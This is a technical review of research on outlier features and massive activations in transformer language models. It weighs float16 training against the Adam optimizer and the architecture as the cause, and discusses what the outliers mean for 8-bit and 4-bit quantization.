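Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that large language models have this kind of coordinate. They defined an outlier feature as a coordinate whose magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6 because 8-bit quantization stopped hurting performance once they treated every feature that large separately. They set the other two thresholds so that only one feature in their smallest model would qualify.

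They examined ten models: four versions of GPT-2, five models from Meta, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. These are the six largest (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better):

| Model | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Tokens affected | Median size of the most common outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta, 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
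| Meta, 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Meta, 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta, 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, when outliers spread to every layer. However, the models on either side of that gap come from different developers. Within Meta's series, the shift happens somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. The spread looked gradual when Dettmers and colleagues plotted it against perplexity instead of size. This suggests that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, and only partly on its size.

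In the 6.7B model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting these coordinates to zero in the larger models raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random coordinates raised it by 0.1%.

Plain 8-bit quantization starts to fail at about the same size. With vector-wise scales, the 13B model's perplexity rose from 12.45 to 16.48, worse than the quantized 6.7B model's 14.13. In an example from a blog post by Dettmers, rounding a vector to 8 bits produces an average error of about 0.015 without an outlier, but 0.12 in a ten-number vector that includes −67.

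The LLM.int8() method splits each matrix product in two. It uses 16 bits for every coordinate that contains a value above 6 and 8 bits for the rest, which hold more than 99.9% of the values, then adds the two results. This brought the 13B model back to a perplexity of 12.45.

LLM.int8() saves memory but not necessarily time. On eight A100 chips, BLOOM-176B took 253 milliseconds per token with LLM.int8() and 239 in bfloat16. A model without troublesome outliers would not need the split. Ahmadian and colleagues used plain vector-wise quantization on a 52-billion-parameter model, which ran 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as in 16 bits and needed about 40% less memory.

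Dettmers and colleagues also suspected a connection between outliers and float16. They suggested that outliers make 16-bit training unstable, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues argue that float16 training helps to cause the outliers. Dettmers and colleagues reasoned that multiplying vectors full of values around 60 can easily exceed the format's maximum. For example, 19 products of 60 × 60 add up to 68,400, which is too large for float16.

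### One architecture, trained eleven ways

Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, set out to explain why OPT-175B, a float16 model, needs special quantization methods like LLM.int8(), while BLOOM-176B, a bfloat16 model, loses little accuracy with simpler ones. But the two models also differ in their data, architecture and training settings.

To separate these factors, the team trained a 6-billion-parameter transformer from scratch under each of 11 combinations of settings. It had first tried models with 410 million parameters, but quantization barely affected those. Each 6B run lasted 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens of web text, and took about three days on 128 TPU cores. All runs used mixed precision with float32 master weights.

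Besides the number format, the team varied gradient clipping, weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step) and dropout (which sets random activations to zero during training).

The team then quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits and compared accuracy on eight tests, including common-sense questions and sentence completion. The last column below is the average of each test's relative change, so it differs slightly from the change in average accuracy. A positive number means the model did slightly better after quantization, which is most likely noise.

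| Settings held fixed | Setting varied | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, no clipping | weight decay 0.1 | 65.99 | 65.90 | −0.09% |
| | weight decay 0.01 | 65.92 | 65.71 | −0.26% |
| | weight decay 0.001 | 66.21 | 65.38 | −1.36% |
| bfloat16, weight decay 0.001 | clipping at 1.0 | 65.37 | 65.65 | +0.41% |
| | no clipping | 66.21 | 65.38 | −1.36% |
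| bfloat16, weight decay 0.1, clipping | no dropout | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.32% |
| | dropout 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.31% |
| | dropout 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.27% |
| | dropout 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.57% |
| weight decay 0.1, clipping | bfloat16 | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.32% |
| | float16 | 64.89 | 64.40 | −0.76% |
| weight decay 0.01, clipping | bfloat16 | 65.42 | 65.90 | +0.77% |
| | float16 | 64.91 | 63.87 | −1.73% |

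Stronger weight decay, gradient clipping and little or no dropout all made the models easier to quantize. Clipping seems to have made weight decay unnecessary for this purpose in bfloat16. With clipping on, the bfloat16 models did slightly better after quantization at all three levels of weight decay.

### How large the effect of the format was

Before quantization, the float16 models were 0.5 to 1 percentage point less accurate than their bfloat16 counterparts, a difference small enough that Ahmadian and colleagues consider their performance similar. Quantization made both float16 models worse and both bfloat16 models slightly better. The float16 model with weaker weight decay already lost a lot of accuracy when quantized at 15,000 steps.

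In their conference slides, Ahmadian and colleagues call the choice between float16 and bfloat16 the most significant of the factors they varied. That holds at a weight decay of 0.01, where the two formats are 2.5 percentage points apart. At 0.1, which BLOOM used, the gap is 1.08 points, smaller than the 1.77-point difference from turning off clipping at the lowest weight decay.

The results on individual tests further weaken the evidence at 0.1. Most of the 0.76% loss comes from Copa100, a set of only 100 questions, on which the float16 model went from 67 correct answers to 64. Without that test, the average loss is 0.23%, and the gap between the formats shrinks to 0.6 points.

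The result at 0.01 is more convincing. Quantization lowered the float16 model's score on six of the eight tests, left one unchanged and raised one. The biggest drop was on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Its accuracy fell from 57.3% to 53.0%, while the matching bfloat16 model's rose from 57.5% to 59.3%.

### What was different inside the float16 model

Ahmadian and colleagues then looked inside the two models with a weight decay of 0.01. They focused on the point where each layer's activations enter the matrix that produces attention's queries, keys and values. This is the first 8-bit product in a layer. In layer 14, halfway through the network, they compared three quantities:

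| Quantity | What it measures | float16 relative to bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization error | root-mean-square difference between the activations before and after rounding to 8 bits | 6.9 times |
| Spread of normalization gains | standard deviation of the learned weights that multiply each coordinate after normalization | 2 times |
| Spectral norm of the attention weights | the most that the matrix can lengthen any vector | 4 times |

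These differences could reinforce each other. A high normalization gain enlarges one coordinate for every token, which is the pattern that vector-wise quantization can't handle. The weight matrix W then multiplies the rounding error and can amplify it by at most W's spectral norm, the largest possible value of ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖. In the worst case, an error 6.9 times as large and an amplification 4 times as strong would produce about 28 times as much error in the output.

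Most other layers showed the same tendencies, but the exact ratios come from this one layer, in the pair where float16 did worst. Ahmadian and colleagues do not give such ratios for the models with a weight decay of 0.1.

The spread of the gains is also a poor guide to how hard other models are to quantize. The gains in OPT's 6.7B model are all exactly 1, so they have no spread, but the model is hard to quantize. Its quantization error at this point was 27.7 times that of Cohere's final 6B model. BLOOM-7.1B's gains are five times as spread out as the Cohere model's, but Ahmadian and colleagues describe BLOOM as relatively robust.

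### Scaling up to 52 billion parameters

To see whether the findings held for larger models, the team combined the best settings: bfloat16, weight decay of 0.1, clipping at 1.0 and no dropout. It trained four models this way for more than 200,000 steps each. The largest took about 20 days to train on 2,048 TPU cores.

| Model | Average accuracy before | After 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 410M | 59.36 | 58.85 |
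| 6B | 72.67 | 72.18 |
| 13B | 72.83 | 72.59 |
| 52B | 77.31 | 77.39 |

The 52B model lost nothing on average, while Ahmadian and colleagues cite a drop of 42% under plain 8-bit quantization for OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size. This is strong evidence that large models don't have to be hard to quantize, and it contradicts the idea that every transformer develops crippling outliers once it is big enough.

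The 52B result is much weaker evidence about float16, because the team trained no float16 model above 6 billion parameters and its 52B recipe also included three other helpful settings. A 52B model trained in float16 with those settings might have quantized well too. Longer training also matters. The fully trained 6B model, which used bfloat16 and all the best settings, lost 0.49 points when quantized, exactly as much as the float16 model with the same weight decay lost at 75,000 steps.

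### Underflow as the explanation

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical stability, particularly underflow in float16. Losing small gradients could plausibly change which weights grow during training.

The team did not test this explanation. It did not report how many gradients underflowed or explain how losing small gradients would make a few activations large. It also had no float32 run for comparison, so it is unclear whether float16 made the activations harder to quantize or bfloat16 made them easier to quantize. Bfloat16's coarser rounding might have added noise that discouraged the model from relying on a few coordinates.

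Neither the paper nor its appendices mention loss scaling. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. One batch contains 256 × 2,048, or 2^19, tokens. If the program averages the loss over all of them, the gradient for each logit is

(p − y) / 2^19

where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Float16 rounds anything below 2^-25 to zero. Without loss scaling, every wrong token with a probability below 1/64 would get no gradient at all. A scale of 2^15 would lower that cutoff to about one in two million.

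The real cutoff may have been lower even without loss scaling, because programs often split a batch across chips and average the loss on each chip separately. The float16 models reached nearly the same accuracy as the others, so float16 must have preserved most of the useful gradients. Still, if the team did not scale the loss, it tested a version of float16 training that teams building large models have long avoided.

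Ahmadian and colleagues' float16 runs failed to converge until they switched normalization to float32, which is standard practice. They do not say which format the bfloat16 runs used for normalization, so the two groups may have differed in more than their training format. They also do not explain how their TPU-v4 chips, which Google designed around bfloat16, handled float16 arithmetic.

The small number of runs is also a limitation. Ahmadian and colleagues give one result for each setting and do not mention random seeds. They trained 17 models in total and describe about that many different settings, so it is hard to know how much two runs with identical settings would have differed.

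One side experiment suggests that the differences might be small. The team trained three bfloat16 models with different ways of encoding word positions, and the effect of quantization varied by no more than 0.06% among them. Some of that agreement must be luck, since answering a single Copa100 question differently changes the average by almost 0.2%.

### Whether the float16 models had outlier features

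Ahmadian and colleagues applied the 2022 definition, with its threshold of 6, to all their 6B variants and to the fully trained models, and found no outlier features. By that definition, the experiment did not show float16 producing outlier features.

They then lowered the threshold to 4.2, the value at which their 410M model had exactly one outlier feature. At this threshold, the 6B float16 model with a weight decay of 0.01 had six outlier features, which affected about 66% of layers and 68% of tokens. The other 6B models still had none. This is the best direct evidence for the claim, because six coordinates that are large across most layers and tokens closely resemble what Dettmers and colleagues had found.

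But the result depends on weak weight decay as well as float16. The float16 model with a weight decay of 0.1 had no outliers, even at the lower threshold. The bfloat16 model with very weak decay and no clipping also had none at that threshold, although it lost 1.36% to quantization, more than that float16 model did.

A relative threshold gave an even less consistent picture. The team counted a coordinate as an outlier if it exceeded the token's mean by four standard deviations:

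| Model | Outlier features by the relative rule | Average change after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 6B, float16, weight decay 0.01 | 8 | −1.73% |
| 6B, float16, weight decay 0.1 | 2 | −0.76% |
| 6B, bfloat16, weight decay 0.1 | 2 | +0.32% |
| 6B, bfloat16, weight decay 0.01 | 0 | +0.77% |
| 6B, bfloat16, weight decay 0.001, no clipping | 2 | −1.36% |

The fully trained 6B model had 7 outliers by this rule, nearly as many as the worst float16 model, and the 410M model had 55. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that the number of outlier features did not clearly predict how much accuracy a model would lose, so they turned to measures like quantization error and spectral norm.

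The broader conclusion, that outliers depend on how a model is trained and not just on its size, is well supported. The narrower claim, that float16 training produces them, rests mainly on one model, which was also trained with weak weight decay.

### BLOOM's smaller models

Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that bfloat16 explains why BLOOM-176B is easier to quantize than OPT-175B. BLOOM-176B was the only open decoder-only model above 50 billion parameters that they knew to be trained in bfloat16. But BigScience trained the five smaller BLOOM models in float16. *BLOOM* lists a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1.0 and no dropout for all six models. The milder of Cohere's two float16 runs used the same settings.

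When a user asked in a Hugging Face discussion why the smaller models used float16 (Arkea, in *bfloat 16 vs float 16*), a BigScience member replied that only V100 chips, which do not support bfloat16, had been available for them.

If the format were the main factor, BLOOM-7.1B should be harder to quantize than BLOOM-176B. Ahmadian and colleagues cite only one comparison, in which the larger model lost more accuracy. When other researchers converted the weights to 4-bit integers, accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 18.7% for the 7B model and 29.5% for the 176B model. This evidence is limited because the models differ in size and the activations stayed in 16 bits, which avoids most of the problems outliers cause. A better test would quantize both weights and activations of the whole BLOOM family to 8 bits.

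Cohere's measurements of other models raise the same problem. They included BLOOM 7.1B, which BigScience trained in float16. Its attention weights still generally had a lower spectral norm than those of the similar-sized OPT model. If Meta also trained that OPT model in float16, as it did OPT-175B, something other than the format must account for the difference.

Position encoding is an unlikely explanation, since the side experiment included both OPT's and BLOOM's methods and found almost no difference between them. BLOOM's extra normalization after the embedding is another possibility, but the Cohere experiments did not include it.

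### Later work

No one appears to have repeated this pretraining comparison. Qi and colleagues compared float16 with bfloat16 in reinforcement learning, but they were studying the mismatch between training and inference, not outliers. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* cites the Cohere work as evidence that the right training settings can reduce outliers, but does not test the format again.

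Research on outliers during training has since moved to shorter formats. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) tracks outliers with a version of kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. In one run that used 8-bit numbers inside attention, kurtosis became abnormal long before the loss diverged. Earlier researchers used the same measure to study outliers in bfloat16 training, so it would also suit a comparison of bfloat16 with float16.

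*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that early in 4-bit training, between about 400 and 5,400 steps, outliers appeared briefly and moved between coordinates, and that later they settled in fixed places. Cohere's float16 runs lasted much longer than that early phase, but they stopped at 75,000 steps, while its fully trained models ran for more than 200,000. Accuracy losses from quantization were still growing with training, so the final gap between the formats could be larger or smaller than the one Ahmadian and colleagues measured.

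## The case that the optimizer and architecture produce outlier features

According to the main rival explanation, outlier features come from how the optimizer updates the weights and from how attention and normalization work, whatever the number format. Ahmadian and colleagues compared float16 with bfloat16 but did not vary the optimizer, so they could not test this explanation. Other teams did vary the optimizer, and several trained models with almost no outliers, one of them in float16.

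### Why Adam has preferred coordinates

The residual stream has no natural axes, because layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices. One could rotate everything written to the stream, undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, and get a network with the same output. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, preserves this symmetry. If two networks differ only by such a rotation and train with SGD on the same data in the same order, they will keep giving the same outputs. With Adam, their outputs diverge because Adam scales each weight's update separately.

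If two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.01, SGD changes them by η and 0.01η, where η is the learning rate. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it changes both weights by η. Its update is therefore at 45 degrees to the first weight's axis, even though the gradient points almost exactly along that axis.

If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.700, 0.714), and Adam again changes both numbers by η. In the original coordinates, this step changes the first weight by 1.41η and leaves the second unchanged. The loss is the same, but Adam moves in a different direction because the axes are different. SGD takes the same step in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found that two equivalent transformers, one a rotated version of the other, diverge from the first iteration under Adam.

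Without preferred coordinates, a large feature would normally point in an arbitrary direction and spread over the whole residual stream. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 60 would add about 60/√1,280, or 1.7, to a typical coordinate. Trained models instead have values of about 60 in single coordinates, so something in training must favour individual coordinates.

The example doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so much more than the others. One likely reason is that Adam's division lets a weight with a tiny but steady gradient change about as fast as one with a large gradient. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied the weights that write to the largest coordinates in Pythia, a family of open models. They estimated how strongly the loss pushed these weights to grow, as a fraction of their size. The raw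 push was about 0.0001, far too weak to overcome Pythia's weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, the push was stronger than the decay for these weights but stayed near zero for weights that write to random coordinates.

### How Elhage and colleagues tested rounding and normalization

Researchers came to suspect the Adam optimizer by ruling out other causes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the model's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. This standard is much looser than the 2022 definition, which also requires a coordinate to be large across many layers and tokens.

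They measured outliers with kurtosis. For one token's activations x, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = mean((x − μ)⁴) / (mean((x − μ)²))²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which means the large values were aligned with individual coordinates.

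Normalization was an obvious candidate for the cause of the outliers, since it has a separate learned gain for each coordinate. A model trained with a single gain for all coordinates and no subtraction of the mean performed as well as the original, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

Rounding was another possible cause. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might keep large and small features in separate coordinates because floating-point addition loses small numbers when they are added to large ones. Elhage and colleagues first rotated the matrices of a trained model. Rotation raised the loss from about 3.02 by much less than the loss normally varies between training runs with different random seeds. The forward pass therefore did not depend on the original coordinates, even with rounding.

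They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both models reached about the same loss as the original, with residual stream kurtosis close to 3. In the first model, the outliers reappeared when the activations were rotated into the layers' coordinates. In the second, where no two layers shared coordinates, only small traces remained. This suggests that outliers build up when many layers work in the same coordinates.

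Elhage and colleagues concluded that numerical precision was not the driving factor, though they called the case "not completely airtight". Adam was the most likely remaining cause, but they did not claim to have proved that it was responsible.

The tests by Elhage and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that rounding in the residual stream favors outliers, but weaker evidence against Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation that small gradients underflow in float16. A 16-bit format rounds the gradient of each weight separately, in the same coordinates in which Adam scales it. The shared rotation moved the residual stream away from those coordinates but left both Adam and the weight gradients in them. They also never retrained the model in a different number format.

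### Training without Adam

A more direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on short children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of the gradient. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the test used a small model.

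In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates. It draws a random rotation Q for each set of weights at the start and keeps it fixed. At every step, it rotates the gradient g to Qg, computes Adam's averages and update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back with Q's transpose.

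They made two changes to the architecture as well. One was a single normalization gain for all coordinates, as in Elhage and colleagues' test. The other, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator in attention:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(xⱼ))

With ordinary softmax, each attention head's weights over the tokens must sum to 1. Softmax-1 allows a head to give every token a weight near zero when its output would not be useful.

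| Optimizer | Attention | Normalization gain | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | softmax-1 | single | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | softmax-1 | single | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | softmax-1 | single | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | softmax-1 | single | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | single | 26.8 | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | single | 27.3 | 323.0 |
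| Adam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | one per coordinate | 26.7 | 380.9 |

The first five rows support the case that Adam produces outlier features. RMSProp, which keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but not its average of gradients, also produced them. Both versions of SGD almost eliminated them. OrthoAdam did too, with nearly the same perplexity as Adam.

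The last three rows show that rotating Adam isn't enough. With ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was 323. With a separate gain for each coordinate, it was 381, higher than Adam's 230 in the same architecture. Kaul and colleagues name adaptive optimizers as the primary cause, but their results fit better with a joint effect of the optimizer, attention and normalization.

The benefit carried over to larger models with all the changes. At 1.4 billion parameters, the harshest of three 8-bit schemes raised perplexity from 13.4 to 45.1 in the ordinary model, but only from 13.3 to 13.5 in the modified one.

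Adam's dependence on the coordinate system may also help it train transformers. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers worse after a random rotation of the parameter space. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports the same for GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. The effect depends on the kind of rotation. OrthoAdam performed almost as well as Adam, and Maes and colleagues found some structured rotations that preserved or improved Adam's performance.

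### A float16 model with almost no outliers

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues trained a set of small models in float16 mixed precision and measured both outliers and 8-bit quantization. This makes the paper the most directly relevant to the dispute over float16.

Their version of kurtosis starts from the typical size sⱼ of each coordinate, its root mean square over all tokens:

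kurtosis = mean(sⱼ⁴) / (mean(sⱼ²))²

It equals 1 when all coordinates are the same size and cannot exceed the number of coordinates. If 767 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 30, it is about 224. These values are not comparable with the ones above, which use a scale on which a normal distribution gives 3.

They tried two ways of reducing outliers. The first was a new layer design, the Outlier Protected block, which removes the usual normalization, multiplies each layer's update by a small factor to control the residual stream, and normalizes the queries and keys so that attention scores cannot grow too large. The second was SOAP, an optimizer that works out a rotation from the gradients, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates and rotates the update back.

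The models had 125 million parameters, used the architecture of Meta's OPT, and were trained on about 12 billion tokens. He and colleagues then quantized both weights and activations to 8 bits. In the table, "faster" means no dropout and a higher learning rate. The SOAP runs also used those settings.

| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
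| Standard | Adam | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard | Adam, faster | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | Adam | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | Adam, faster | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Outlier Protected | Adam, faster | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
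| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The best combination had a kurtosis of 1.2, close to the minimum, and 8-bit quantization raised its perplexity by only 0.16. This shows that float16 training does not have to produce outliers. But the models were small. He and colleagues also did not train them in bfloat16, so they could not tell whether float16 had worsened the outliers in the standard model.

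Kurtosis is only a rough guide to quantization error. A kurtosis of 28.8 did little harm with gated attention, which lets the model turn down a head's output, but a similar value was disastrous in the standard architecture. Removing dropout raised kurtosis in all three architectures, although Ahmadian and colleagues had found that little or no dropout made models easier to quantize.

The Outlier Protected block also reduced outliers in larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Adam, average kurtosis rose above 600 with standard layers but stayed below 10 with the Outlier Protected block, at about the same loss. Those runs covered only 6 billion tokens, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the new block still had much smaller outliers after 90 billion.

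Increasing Adam's ε from 10^-8 to 10^-5 also kept kurtosis below 10 in the standard 7-billion-parameter model, but it slowed training considerably. A larger ε makes Adam scale updates to weights with small gradients less aggressively, so the result fits the view that this scaling is part of the cause of outlier features.

He and colleagues linked outliers to another problem, in which a layer makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. Let X be a matrix of activations with n tokens and d coordinates, scaled so that its mean square is 1. Then

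n²d × kurtosis + A = B

where A is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX, which measure how strongly pairs of coordinates vary together, and B is the sum of the squared entries of XXᵀ, which are the dot products between tokens. If the tokens all become alike, B approaches its maximum of n²d², so either kurtosis or A has to grow. The equation does not determine which. In a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the largest outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average correlation between tokens above 0.8.

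Smaller changes to the architecture may not prevent outlier features. Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers still appeared with slight variations such as a different position encoding, normalization after the embedding, scaled residual connections and different initializations.

### A trillion tokens without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this approach in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens with three changes.

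The first change was to replace Adam with Muon for most of the weights. Muon writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the amounts by which the gradient matrix stretches in each direction. It then uses approximately UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient rotates the update with it, so Muon has no preferred coordinates.

The second change was a single normalization gain. The third was an extra learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output head. Park and colleagues still trained the embedding with Adam because Muon would have been slower there. The extra matrices spread any resulting outliers across many coordinates.

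They tested the parts on runs of 100 billion tokens:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embedding | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| All three changes | 0.04 |

Switching most of the weights to Muon barely reduced kurtosis. Adding just one of the other two changes brought it down to 67 or 703, depending on which one was added. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' result that changing the optimizer alone is not enough.

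The full method prevented outliers throughout training on one trillion tokens and slowed training by only about 2%. With both models' weights and activations in 4 bits, the model trained this way averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a matching model trained with Adam averaged 26.5 and scored near chance on several of them.

Park and colleagues also tried to repair the Adam model after training. Its perplexity was 14,476 with simple rounding to 4 bits and 16.6 with QuaRot, a quantization method that rotates the activations before rounding them. Rotation preserves the information in the activations, so most of the damage from simple rounding must have come from large values in a few coordinates.

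### Massive activations and attention sinks

Arguments that the architecture is responsible mainly concern massive activations, which occur in single coordinates at particular tokens, usually the first. They tend to appear with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Outlier features are large across many tokens, so an explanation of massive activations may only partly explain them. Because massive activations affect only a few tokens, they also harm vector-wise quantization less than outlier features do.

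Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention processes it in the same way whatever text follows. This pushes its vector toward a particular direction.
2. An early feed-forward layer amplifies that direction. The layer multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output in a few coordinates grows roughly with the square of the input's component in that direction. Doubling the component quadruples the output.
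3. The residual stream carries these huge values through the middle layers, until one or more late layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.
4. The few huge values dominate the vector after normalization. The result is nearly the same vector every time, and attention heads can learn to use it as a fixed place to put attention.

With ordinary softmax, an attention head that has nothing useful to add can put most of its weight on the first token, whose value vector changes little from text to text.

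Sun and colleagues tested this account by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Adding a gate that depended on the current activations to each attention head cut the share of heads with attention sinks from 46% to 6% and made the largest activations about 20 times smaller, without changing perplexity. An extra normalization step on each layer's output made massive activations about seven times smaller but left 45% of heads with sinks. Park and colleagues' model also kept its sinks without massive activations.

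Researchers still disagree about what triggers the amplification. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer. But *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that part of an earlier explanation applies to only a few models. It proposes instead that a single channel triggers massive activations in the feed-forward layer's output when the channel's value is extreme enough.

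These accounts explain how a trained model produces massive activations, but not why training makes them so large. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the answer in the backward pass. If later tokens t give the first token attention weights aₜ, and gₜ is the gradient of a head's output at token t, then the gradient for the first token's value vector is

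Σ aₜgₜ

When thousands of tokens attend to the first token, their gradients add up there. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the other early tokens.

Normalization then limits the gradient it passes back to at most the incoming gradient times the largest gain, divided by the root mean square of the activations. A token with activations ten times as large therefore has a tenth of the limit. Chen and colleagues suggest that training makes the first token's activations large because this limits its gradients. To test this, they weakened the gradients on the path through the value vectors. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations became much smaller.

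Models do not seem to need very large activations to perform well. *TWEO* describes a loss term that reduced the largest outliers from more than 10,000 to less than 20. Training in 8-bit floating point, which had collapsed without this term, then performed about as well as training in bfloat16.

### Whether weight decay makes outliers grow

McClendon and colleagues' experiments show weight decay limiting the growth of activations, although their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". The typical size of activations kept rising when they turned weight decay off near the peak, but fell by 11% at a constant learning rate when they left it on. These results appear consistent with those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that stronger weight decay made models easier to quantize, at least without gradient clipping.

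Weight decay shrinks the weights behind a massive activation by a fraction proportional to λ, the decay setting, at each step. Adam's updates make them grow by a fraction that gets smaller as the activation gets larger. Growth stops when the two balance. The size at the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, which is what the balance would give if Adam's push fell with the square of the activation's size m:

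c / m² = λ, so m = √(c / λ)

Here c is a constant. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 would make the peak about 3.2 times smaller. McClendon and colleagues chose the power of m to fit their measurements, so the formula describes the result and is not independent evidence for it. The formula also covers only the rise and the peak. At a weight decay of 0.1, the activation later shrank while the weights producing it were still growing, and the researchers could not explain why.

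Sun and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a much larger model. The largest activation was 3,818 with a weight decay of 0.1 and 12,275 without it.

The 2026 experiments are therefore consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion that weight decay helps, but they measured the absolute size of activations, while quantization depends on their relative size. In one layer of McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation began to shrink halfway through training, but the typical activation shrank faster, so the ratio between them kept rising and reached about 400.

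McClendon and colleagues trained their own models in bfloat16, and massive activations still grew in them. Very large activations can therefore appear without float16.

### What would separate the two views

One test would be to train the same model in float32, bfloat16 and float16, using both Adam and an optimizer such as SOAP or Muon in each format. If the format is the main cause of outliers, they should be clearly larger in float16 than in float32 with the same optimizer. If Adam and the architecture are the main cause, outliers should be similar in size across the three formats with Adam, and changing the optimizer should affect them much more than changing the format.

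The float32 runs would provide the baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues lacked. The float16 runs would need loss scaling, and normalization would have to use the same precision in every run. Recording how many gradients underflow would also help.

Each combination would need to be trained with several random seeds. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their seed, and no two shared any of their three largest coordinates. The number of large coordinates also varied, so a difference of a few outlier features between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

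Testing every combination of three formats and two optimizers with three seeds would take 18 runs. At 6 billion parameters, the size Ahmadian and colleagues used, that would take about 54 days on their 128 TPU cores if each run took three days, and the float32 runs would take longer. A first version could use much less compute, because Kaul and colleagues measured clear differences in kurtosis at 130 million parameters.

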